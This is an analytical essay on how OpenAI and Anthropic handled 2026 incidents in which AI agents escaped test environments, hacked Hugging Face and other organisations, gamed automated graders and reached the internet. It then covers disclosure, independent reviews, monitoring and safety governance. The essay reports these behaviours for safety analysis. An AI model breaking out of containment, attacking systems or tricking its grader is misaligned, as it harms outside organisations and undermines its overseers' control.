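Most of the summer's measures concern containment, monitoring and cyberattacks. OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but not biological weapons, political manipulation or how models treat users in distress. The company says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but it doesn't say what they had been working on before. From outside, this looks similar to the case of the hypothetical team that spent all 60 of its person-weeks on containment.

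Stopping evaluations also cut off information about the models, as threat rigidity would predict. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' cyber abilities just when those abilities had surprised both companies. OpenAI blocked even its own researchers from running the model that had done most of the damage.

One reply is that a company has to contain a failure first. If it doesn't know how its agents got out, running more of them in the same environment puts other people at risk, whatever the tests are meant to measure. A report on a cyberattack will naturally discuss cybersecurity, and the lack of any mention of biological weapons doesn't mean that anyone stopped testing for them.

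Most of the halts were also short. By 7 August, OpenAI had tested Astra enough to conclude that it could not rule out the model being Critical. By the end of the month, Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI still had many research runs on hold in mid-August, but it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it sacrificed its other safety aims to restart training.

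The investigations also produced information that the ordinary tests had not. OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and test runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and was willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic had started with a containment failure and found a possible cause of several other harms, so a company that concentrates on one incident may still learn about other risks.

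Anthropic's August Risk Report is weaker evidence that the company kept paying attention to a wide range of risks after it found the break-ins, because the period it covers ended before then. The report assesses four kinds of threat, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of them, including known chemical and biological weapons.

The evidence is consistent with the companies testing less for a short time and then broadening their aims, at least for how models behave inside the companies. It doesn't show whether other safety work lost staff in the meantime. Finding out would require figures on staff time by type of harm, which neither company has published.

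OpenAI also lost several people who might have defended its other aims. By 19 August, its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The list alone doesn't show that the departures were connected to the attack or that anyone's work stopped.

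### Pausing alone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that summer for an international framework that could slow AI development. Signatories said "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible for one company to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Threat rigidity predicts more dissent when people blame their own organisation for a threat. The petition may not be an example of this, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape its wording, so an OpenAI employee who signed it wasn't necessarily defying management.

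OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without an agreement, which counts against the strongest version of the signatories' claim. But pausing put them at less of a competitive disadvantage than usual, because each had a close rival that was also dealing with an incident, and neither had to take its products off the market. Their pauses are therefore poor evidence of what either would do if it alone had a problem and the other was about to release a better model.

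Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took OpenAI's pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Axios cautioned that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

### How quickly the companies disclosed incidents

The time between an incident and its publication depends on how quickly the developer notices what happened, which depends on its monitoring, and how quickly it then decides to tell people. A company can be slow to notice an incident but quick to disclose it, or the reverse.

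| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it told the public | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use message boards and get online without permission | From May 2026 | Late May, by one team | 5 August | About ten weeks |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal service | From 26 June | 5 July | August | At least a month |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | One day |
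| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Six days |

OpenAI acted fastest when somebody outside the company already knew about the incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. By then OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement secret for long.

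The incidents inside OpenAI's own systems became public much later. Some of that delay was reasonable, because companies don't usually announce every internal security problem, and publishing a flaw in widely used software before its maker can fix it helps attackers. But OpenAI could have warned other developers about the agents' behaviour without describing the flaw. That warning might have been useful, since Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found three within a day.

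During the six days Anthropic took to disclose the break-ins, it told the affected organisations and its evaluation partner on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. No outsider appears to have traced the break-ins to Anthropic before it came forward, so its disclosure is in one respect better evidence of candour than OpenAI's quicker one. However, Anthropic's detection was much worse than OpenAI's. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months, and adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

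Early disclosure can also leave out a lot. OpenAI's first statement, published on 21 July, credited the company's security team with discovering the suspicious activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). The team received an alert on 19 July, but by then the attack was about a week old and Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier. The statement did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July. A week later, OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. Some of these gaps result from publishing before an investigation is finished, and waiting for a complete account would have left other developers uninformed for another month.

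Incidents that do not involve a break-in can take longer to become public. In one case, where no outside victim was waiting for an explanation, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were missing from its contractors' platforms until April. The Next Web dates the public disclosure to 14 August, about four months later.

### What the independent reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed to answer seven questions:

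- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed, which OpenAI asked them to add

The reviewers examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. This correction is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence.

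OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit for the reviewers, but after they identified gaps, it invited them back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. The reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The reviewers could study only a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The reviewers say it formally began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, they did not investigate the behaviour that staff had seen in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their remit also excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the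 right remedies.

Because of these omissions, independent reviewers have examined almost none of OpenAI's own decisions. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser. OpenAI is the public's only source on why staff let the June run continue, what leaders knew when testing restarted on 7 July and how well the August measures are working.

The reviewers also had limited evidence within their remit. They could not run the main model involved. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had taken part in the attack, and they found errors in its work. (Greenblatt estimates in a separate summary that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.) OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the reviewers say that the text points out any removal that was important to their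 conclusions.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their choices during drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions. A company can therefore influence a review without cutting anything from it, because the reviewers hope to be invited back.

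At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR. In a later assessment of its own, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added more in-depth tests for this kind of misalignment, including a hacking task that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's central questions are what motivated the models and how their training and deployment produced those motives. Answering them about the Hugging Face attack would not require an investigator to ask why OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before its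 agents got back online.

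## Do the lessons of an incident last, and do they spread?

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their changes within six weeks of discovering the break-ins that came to light in July 2026. It is too soon to know whether those changes will last. In older industries, where records go back decades, researchers have measured how long organisations keep learning from a failure.

### Rockets, airlines and medicines

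Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 satellite and spacecraft launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. After a year, an organisation still had 89% of what it had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what it had learned from a success.

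These percentages are estimates from a statistical model in which past launches count for less over time, not measurements of what engineers remembered. If the rates stay constant, half the lesson of a failure is lost after about six years (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50), and half the lesson of a success in under eight months. The result may make organisations that fail look better than they are, because those that give up after a disaster make no more launches and drop out of the comparison.

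The benefit also seems to depend on people recognising that a failure occurred. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. The next year foam came off *Columbia*, and the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost. The investigation that followed produced 29 recommendations. Madsen and Desai found that organisations generally learn little from near misses. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises managers to study small failures before a large one happens, and warns them against just firing the people involved.

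Some failures teach more than others. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of causes of type i. An airline with four causes of the same type scores 0, and one with four causes, each of a different type, scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

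Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents later. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety was associated with about 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. The benefit was mostly confined to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Repeated experience with one type of cause did not reduce later causes of that type, except in accidents that had only one cause.

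One airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might help. A pilot had an accident after deciding to take off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, another of the airline's planes lost oil from both engines because a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace some covers. The pilot and the crew had both been hurrying, at an airline that prized on-time departures. The airline discovered this only because two such different accidents made it look for a common cause. Just retraining the pilot and the crew would not have removed the pressure to hurry.

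The best-fitting statistical model included only events from the previous three years. It weighted last year's events fully, those from the year before at two-thirds, and the oldest at one-third. This is weak evidence that lessons last only three years, because other ways of counting gave similar results.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler explain why an organisation might have to relearn a lesson. They built their theory on NASA's *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters, which happened 17 years apart, and tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. After a serious error, a company focuses more on safety and less on other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. The focus on safety then weakens, the company returns to its other aims, and new errors follow.

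This conflicts with the rocket study less than it might seem to, because an organisation can know exactly what went wrong five years ago and still spend less time and money on preventing it. In the theory, organisations forget even without competitors, though competitors would presumably speed up the forgetting by making it more harmful to neglect innovation.

A delay in responding to one error may also affect how well an organisation learns from later ones, according to a simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. Research on forgetting after crises is also still at an early stage, and Broekema (2025) wrote *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* mainly to encourage more of it.

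### The flattering update to ChatGPT

The AI incident with the longest available follow-up is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began rolling out in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had noticed a problem by 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and started withdrawing the update the next day.

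OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It thinks this and several other changes, each of which looked useful by itself, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer also blamed the standing instructions the update launched with.

Before launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

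OpenAI doesn't mention a rival in its account, so the incident is poor evidence that competition causes such mistakes. It does show how a company can give too much weight to whether customers like a product, which is also what a company worried about losing customers would watch most closely.

OpenAI promised six improvements, besides adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process:

- to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions
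- to let volunteers try some models before launch
- to give more weight to hands-on testing
- to improve its automated tests and its trials with small groups of users
- to test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The added test is the easiest of these commitments to check. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports results for sycophancy, so the company had begun testing for it within about three months. Publishing a score is less than the company promised, however, because it doesn't show that the company would delay a launch over a bad result.

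OpenAI's promise to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour would have changed the most. Before the promise, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used results on deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release. The clearest public sign of a change came in late September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over a behaviour problem. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. But the decision came 17 months after the promise and two months after the discovery of the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may explain it better.

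It is hard to hold OpenAI to its other promises. It promised early trials with volunteers only "in some cases", so skipping them for any one launch doesn't break the promise. Outsiders could learn how much weight testers' impressions carry only from the records of launch decisions, which might come out if a court ordered OpenAI to produce them. Long system cards for major models don't show whether OpenAI explains the limits of small updates, because it was already publishing cards for big launches in 2025.

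OpenAI also made these promises in a blog post. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, issued ten days before the update finished rolling out, covers only severe harm, so comparing versions of the framework would not reveal whether OpenAI had stopped letting testers' impressions block a launch. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting "critical safety incidents", but a chatbot that flatters people would probably not count as one. For harmful manipulation, a related risk, OpenAI relies on monitoring after release, even though the April 2025 incident showed that it needed a test before release.

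### A warning that people explained away

The lesson may not have reached the rest of OpenAI. In April 2025, testers sensed a problem, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good. In June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the on-call staff let the run continue. Both times, someone had a warning that was hard to interpret, and the default was to carry on.

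Different people made the two decisions, and the on-call staff had a better excuse because the models were supposed to be hacking. Still, this is the kind of shared cause the airline executive described, and anyone who treated the first incident as a fault in ChatGPT's personality would have had no reason to look for the same cause in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts, which makes pausing the default, addresses this cause, but the company adopted it only after the second failure. The rule also covers only alerts about running systems, not testers' unease about a product.

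OpenAI's alignment tests also spread piecemeal. In 2025 the company said that bad behaviour should stop a launch, but its alignment tests for internal use were still new with Astra in 2026. The 2025 promise did not cover internal use, so OpenAI did not break it, but it took another incident for the company to extend the idea to models that customers never see.

### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, two months after OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident. It then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

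The incident is evidence that the summer's repairs had not solved the general problem. OpenAI had by then tightened its test environments and networks, but a model still got online by a different route. This is consistent with the airline study, which found that past failures of one type rarely prevented later ones of the same type unless the cause was simple.

OpenAI's response, however, had improved a great deal since early July, when the company closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber evaluations within two days. In September it stopped far more work, and it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments before it restarted. In its August account, the company had said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

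The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, barred internet access and improved its ability to shut agents down. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes more effort to exploit, and the agents had shown in July that they would make an effort.

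One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Users got the fix months later, only after OpenAI reported the flaw, so an exercise meant to protect one company's training runs also protected other users of the software.

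On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, described a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year in which they found several new vulnerabilities. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times doesn't say when in 2026 the review took place, so we can't use the findings to judge how well the August repairs worked.

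OpenAI had also kept searching its records after explaining the failure everybody knew about. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, whereas its July statements had named or counted only Hugging Face and four other services. "Unauthorised activity" may cover anything from a stray request to a break-in, so the larger number doesn't mean there were 100 more attacks. Organisations in the rocket study mostly failed to keep looking in this way when they had near misses.

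### Repair or wider change

Most incidents have led to some repairs, which each make a known failure less likely, and some wider changes to what the company tries to prevent or who has to be satisfied before work goes ahead. The repairs are further along than the wider changes.

| Incident | Repair | Wider change | Follow-up by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025 | Withdrawal of the update, tests for sycophancy | Promise to let bad behaviour block launches | 19 months |
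| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | More secure test environments | Monitoring of much more internal work, promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Four months |
| Anthropic models' three break-ins, discovered July 2026 | Stricter rules for outside testers' environments | Monitoring of most other internal use of agents | Four months |
| OpenAI model's internet access, September 2026 | Patches, no internet access | Proposal to require safety cases before large training runs | Two months since training resumed |

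The new monitoring is the most substantial of the wider changes. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and its internal use of advanced models, and did not monitor every training or evaluation job that used tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the new system, in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This system could catch misbehaviour unrelated to the July attack if OpenAI trains the classifiers to recognise it.

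OpenAI proposed on 28 September that developers should need a safety case before a large training run. A safety case has to cover failures that haven't happened yet, as well as the known ones that a patch would fix. The requirement would also move the decision earlier, before a dangerous model exists. The proposal's value depends on who judges the safety case and whether they can reject it, because a developer that approves its own safety cases would still have the same incentives.

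OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. It was already under way in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took it as an admission that the framework was outdated. The new version could be stricter or looser, so the promise of a rewrite is weak evidence of OpenAI's aims. Readers will have to compare the two versions commitment by commitment, as Zhu did with earlier revisions.

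In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident involving its models, according to Reuters. If the model broke in after Anthropic's summer repairs, the repairs failed to prevent the break-in, but if it broke in earlier, the disclosure suggests that Anthropic was still searching its records.

In October, besides making its own repairs, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as the design of its models. Outsiders with this access could notice a near miss that the company would never have announced. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research had a similar purpose, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

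### What could undo the repairs

On 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising concerns. The three deny leaking anything. They say that they were pushing for more cooperation on safety across the industry, and that they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

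No public evidence connects the firings with the restart, and a company can have good reason to protect its designs from competitors. But even if the firings were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking openly. Wang said she feared that staff would now be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, OpenAI will learn less from its near misses, because outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them where to look.

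The researchers had also objected to new model designs that could improve performance while making a model's reasoning harder to follow. If OpenAI adopted a design whose reasoning its monitors can't read, it could lose much of the protection it gets from monitoring, even if it kept every rule it wrote that summer. The new classifiers might make up for some of the loss, since they inspect the model's internal activity directly. OpenAI's research leaders told the Wall Street Journal that keeping models open to monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. A developer that kept the more readable design while its rivals switched could end up with the slower model.

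## Which features of a company weaken or strengthen the effect?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete for many of the same customers, staff and investors, but they don't all respond to this competition in the same way. xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025 without publishing a safety report, whereas Anthropic held back new models in November 2026 although no particular danger had forced it to. How the companies are organised may explain part of the difference. Social scientists would call such a feature a "moderator", a factor that strengthens or weakens another effect, here the effect of competitive pressure on safety decisions.

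There are only a few leading AI developers, and they differ in many ways, so nobody can isolate the influence of any one feature. Banks, factories and aircraft makers allow better comparisons, though their businesses are very different from AI development.

### Who can stop a release

If the person responsible for a company's revenue also decides on releases, a rival's launch directly affects those decisions. The effect should be weaker if someone whose pay and career don't depend on the release also has to approve it.

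Few developers say in writing that they have such a person. Stelling and colleagues scored the governance rules in twelve companies' safety frameworks, and the median score was 20%. A company that copied the best rule any of the twelve had adopted on each point would score 75%. The gap between those two scores is wider for governance than for identifying, analysing or treating risks. One explanation they offer is that AI developers are failing to adopt rules that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to appoint risk officers and auditors.

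The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, because eight of the twelve frameworks don't mention one. Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy didn't make clear whether this officer makes the decisions or challenges the people who make them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, score 0% on internal audit, in which employees who don't manage a risk check that the controls on it work. OpenAI scores 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, but only 50% for the advisory group's ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it.

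These scores measure documents, and a company could have good rules and ignore them. Zhu's study of revised frameworks covers seven of the same companies, so it allows a rough check. The last column gives the proportion of material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them.

| Developer | Governance score | Changes that loosened commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 88% |
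| OpenAI | 35% | 94% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 69% |
| Naver | 18% | 73% |
| xAI | 16% | 65% |
| Meta | 15% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 58% |

The companies at the top of the table have the highest percentages in the last column, though they should have the lowest if written governance rules held commitments in place. The rank correlation is 0.89, but seven companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. The most likely reason for the pattern is that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the most, so they had the most to take back. The comparison therefore doesn't show that good governance weakens commitments, but it also doesn't support the idea that written rules protect them.

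When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its board committee gained a stronger power to halt releases, even those that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. Delaware's attorney general, who could have opposed the restructuring, secured this condition. No such halt appears to have become public.

Formal authority can also fail if employees oppose the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without employees. A safety officer who blocked a popular launch might face similar opposition.

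Outside AI, the case for separate reporting lines is stronger. Barkett and colleagues point out that NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch *Challenger*, and recommend giving safety staff a power to delay that managers under such pressure can't override. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better returns during the financial crisis of 2007–08 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Careful banks may have been more likely to choose that reporting line, and a bank's losses fall largely on the bank, whereas the losses from an AI disaster would not fall largely on the developer. Still, this is reasonable evidence that reporting lines matter, but the evidence that any AI developer has the right ones is weak.

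### Resources that managers can't take back

Safety researchers and customers need the same computer chips. When a product is popular, any chip used for experiments on future dangers can't serve customers. Competition for customers therefore means that a company gives up more business by doing safety research, even if nobody there has come to think the research is less important. Fixing a budget for safety research in advance is supposed to protect it from this pressure.

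OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more capable than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", a fixed amount that wouldn't grow as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, for example, the team would have received 20 units over four years, or five a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team's share would have been 1%.

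In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although its total never came close to even the fixed amount the company had promised. There was no clear rule for calculating the 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. On this evidence OpenAI did not keep the pledge. The sources are unnamed people and a team leader who had just quit, but OpenAI could easily have published the figures if it had delivered the chips.

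In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for far more capable AI. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a small group that explained the company's purpose to staff and the public. The disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team followed in July. The closures suggest that OpenAI's safety work focused more on the near term, since Superalignment and AGI Readiness both worked on systems that nobody had built yet. Such work is easier to cut because no product depends on its results. The closures don't show that OpenAI employed fewer safety staff, because it generally moved the people to other teams.

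Other safety spending is harder to cut under competitive pressure. OpenAI's spending on monitoring, for example, grows whenever staff use the monitored models more, so a new model increases that spending rather than taking chips away from it. But monitoring current models can't replace safety research on the models of 2030.

Money doesn't guarantee broad aims either. The newspapers in Clark Gilbert's study spent more on the internet when they felt threatened, but they kept their old routines. The Superalignment case is decent evidence that a public pledge alone won't protect a budget, but it only weakly supports the claim that rivals caused the shortfall, because even a monopolist would have had to divide its chips between customers and researchers.

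### Room to object

When a company is under pressure, its leaders may hear less of what they need to know. Staff who can object without risking their jobs could counteract this, if someone is required to respond to their objections.

Leike said publicly in May 2024 that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, so they presumably already knew his view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up equity makes it more credible that he believed his warning, though it isn't evidence that he was right.

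Resignations are a biased sample of what staff think. Suppose five of a company's 100 safety researchers resign in protest and explain why. The public hears from five critics, whether the other 95 are content or privately agree with them. Satisfied people seldom say so publicly, which makes a company look worse than it is. But unhappy people may stay for the money or in the hope of improving things, and some of those who leave keep quiet, which makes it look better. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had put departing staff at risk of losing vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report, but nobody knows how much criticism they had already deterred.

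Some current employees seem to share the doubts of those who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because of safety concerns. According to Mills, current employees have since invited him to talk about his research, and he says people inside the companies continually argue about whether the companies should stop.

Companies' written protections for whistleblowers vary widely. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic 90% for letting staff report violations anonymously, promising to protect them from retaliation and ruling out agreements that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scores 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but contains no promise against retaliation. The score covers only the framework, and OpenAI may make that promise elsewhere.

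California's law has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It forbids retaliation against people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have good reason to report a specific and substantial danger. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. An engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on other laws. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

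That last limit matters because OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni, who is not a neutral source, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

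Safety research from other industries suggests that speaking up isn't enough. Barkett and colleagues note that before the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and their superiors followed procedure in overruling them. They recommend that a company record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure. Kroll and colleagues would go further and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. These proposals are sensible, but neither work tests them. There is fairly good evidence that fear keeps information from leaders, but little evidence that formal protection leads to safer releases.

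### Owners and investors

Investors can pass competitive pressure on to a company by demanding growth. The founders of both Anthropic and OpenAI tried to limit investors' influence.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, after submitting a confidential draft filing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). The shares were offered at $83 and began trading on 19 November at $111.50. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the seven founders, who together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share that elects four of the seven directors.

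The trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing the fourth requires the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect the remaining three. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust altogether if the employees side with them, and the trust would gain real control only after enough founders had left.

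So the structure protects Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders much more than it protects the public from those leaders. Whether this weakens competitive pressure depends on what the founders want. Thezvi reads the same filing as saying that Anthropic will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

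Anthropic's finances both weaken and strengthen the effect of competitive pressure. At the end of September the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Proceeds of about $79.4 billion from its share sale bring the total to roughly $211 billion, three times the $69.8 billion it must pay suppliers in the next twelve months, so it can afford a delay. But it has promised suppliers about $895 billion in total, nearly all for computing, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Those contracts make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast.

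Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University had said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic paused its releases eleven days after the listing, so it has at least begun to keep the promise, and it went further alone than thezvi had expected from the filing. However, it had plenty of cash when it paused and had not yet reported its first results to public shareholders.

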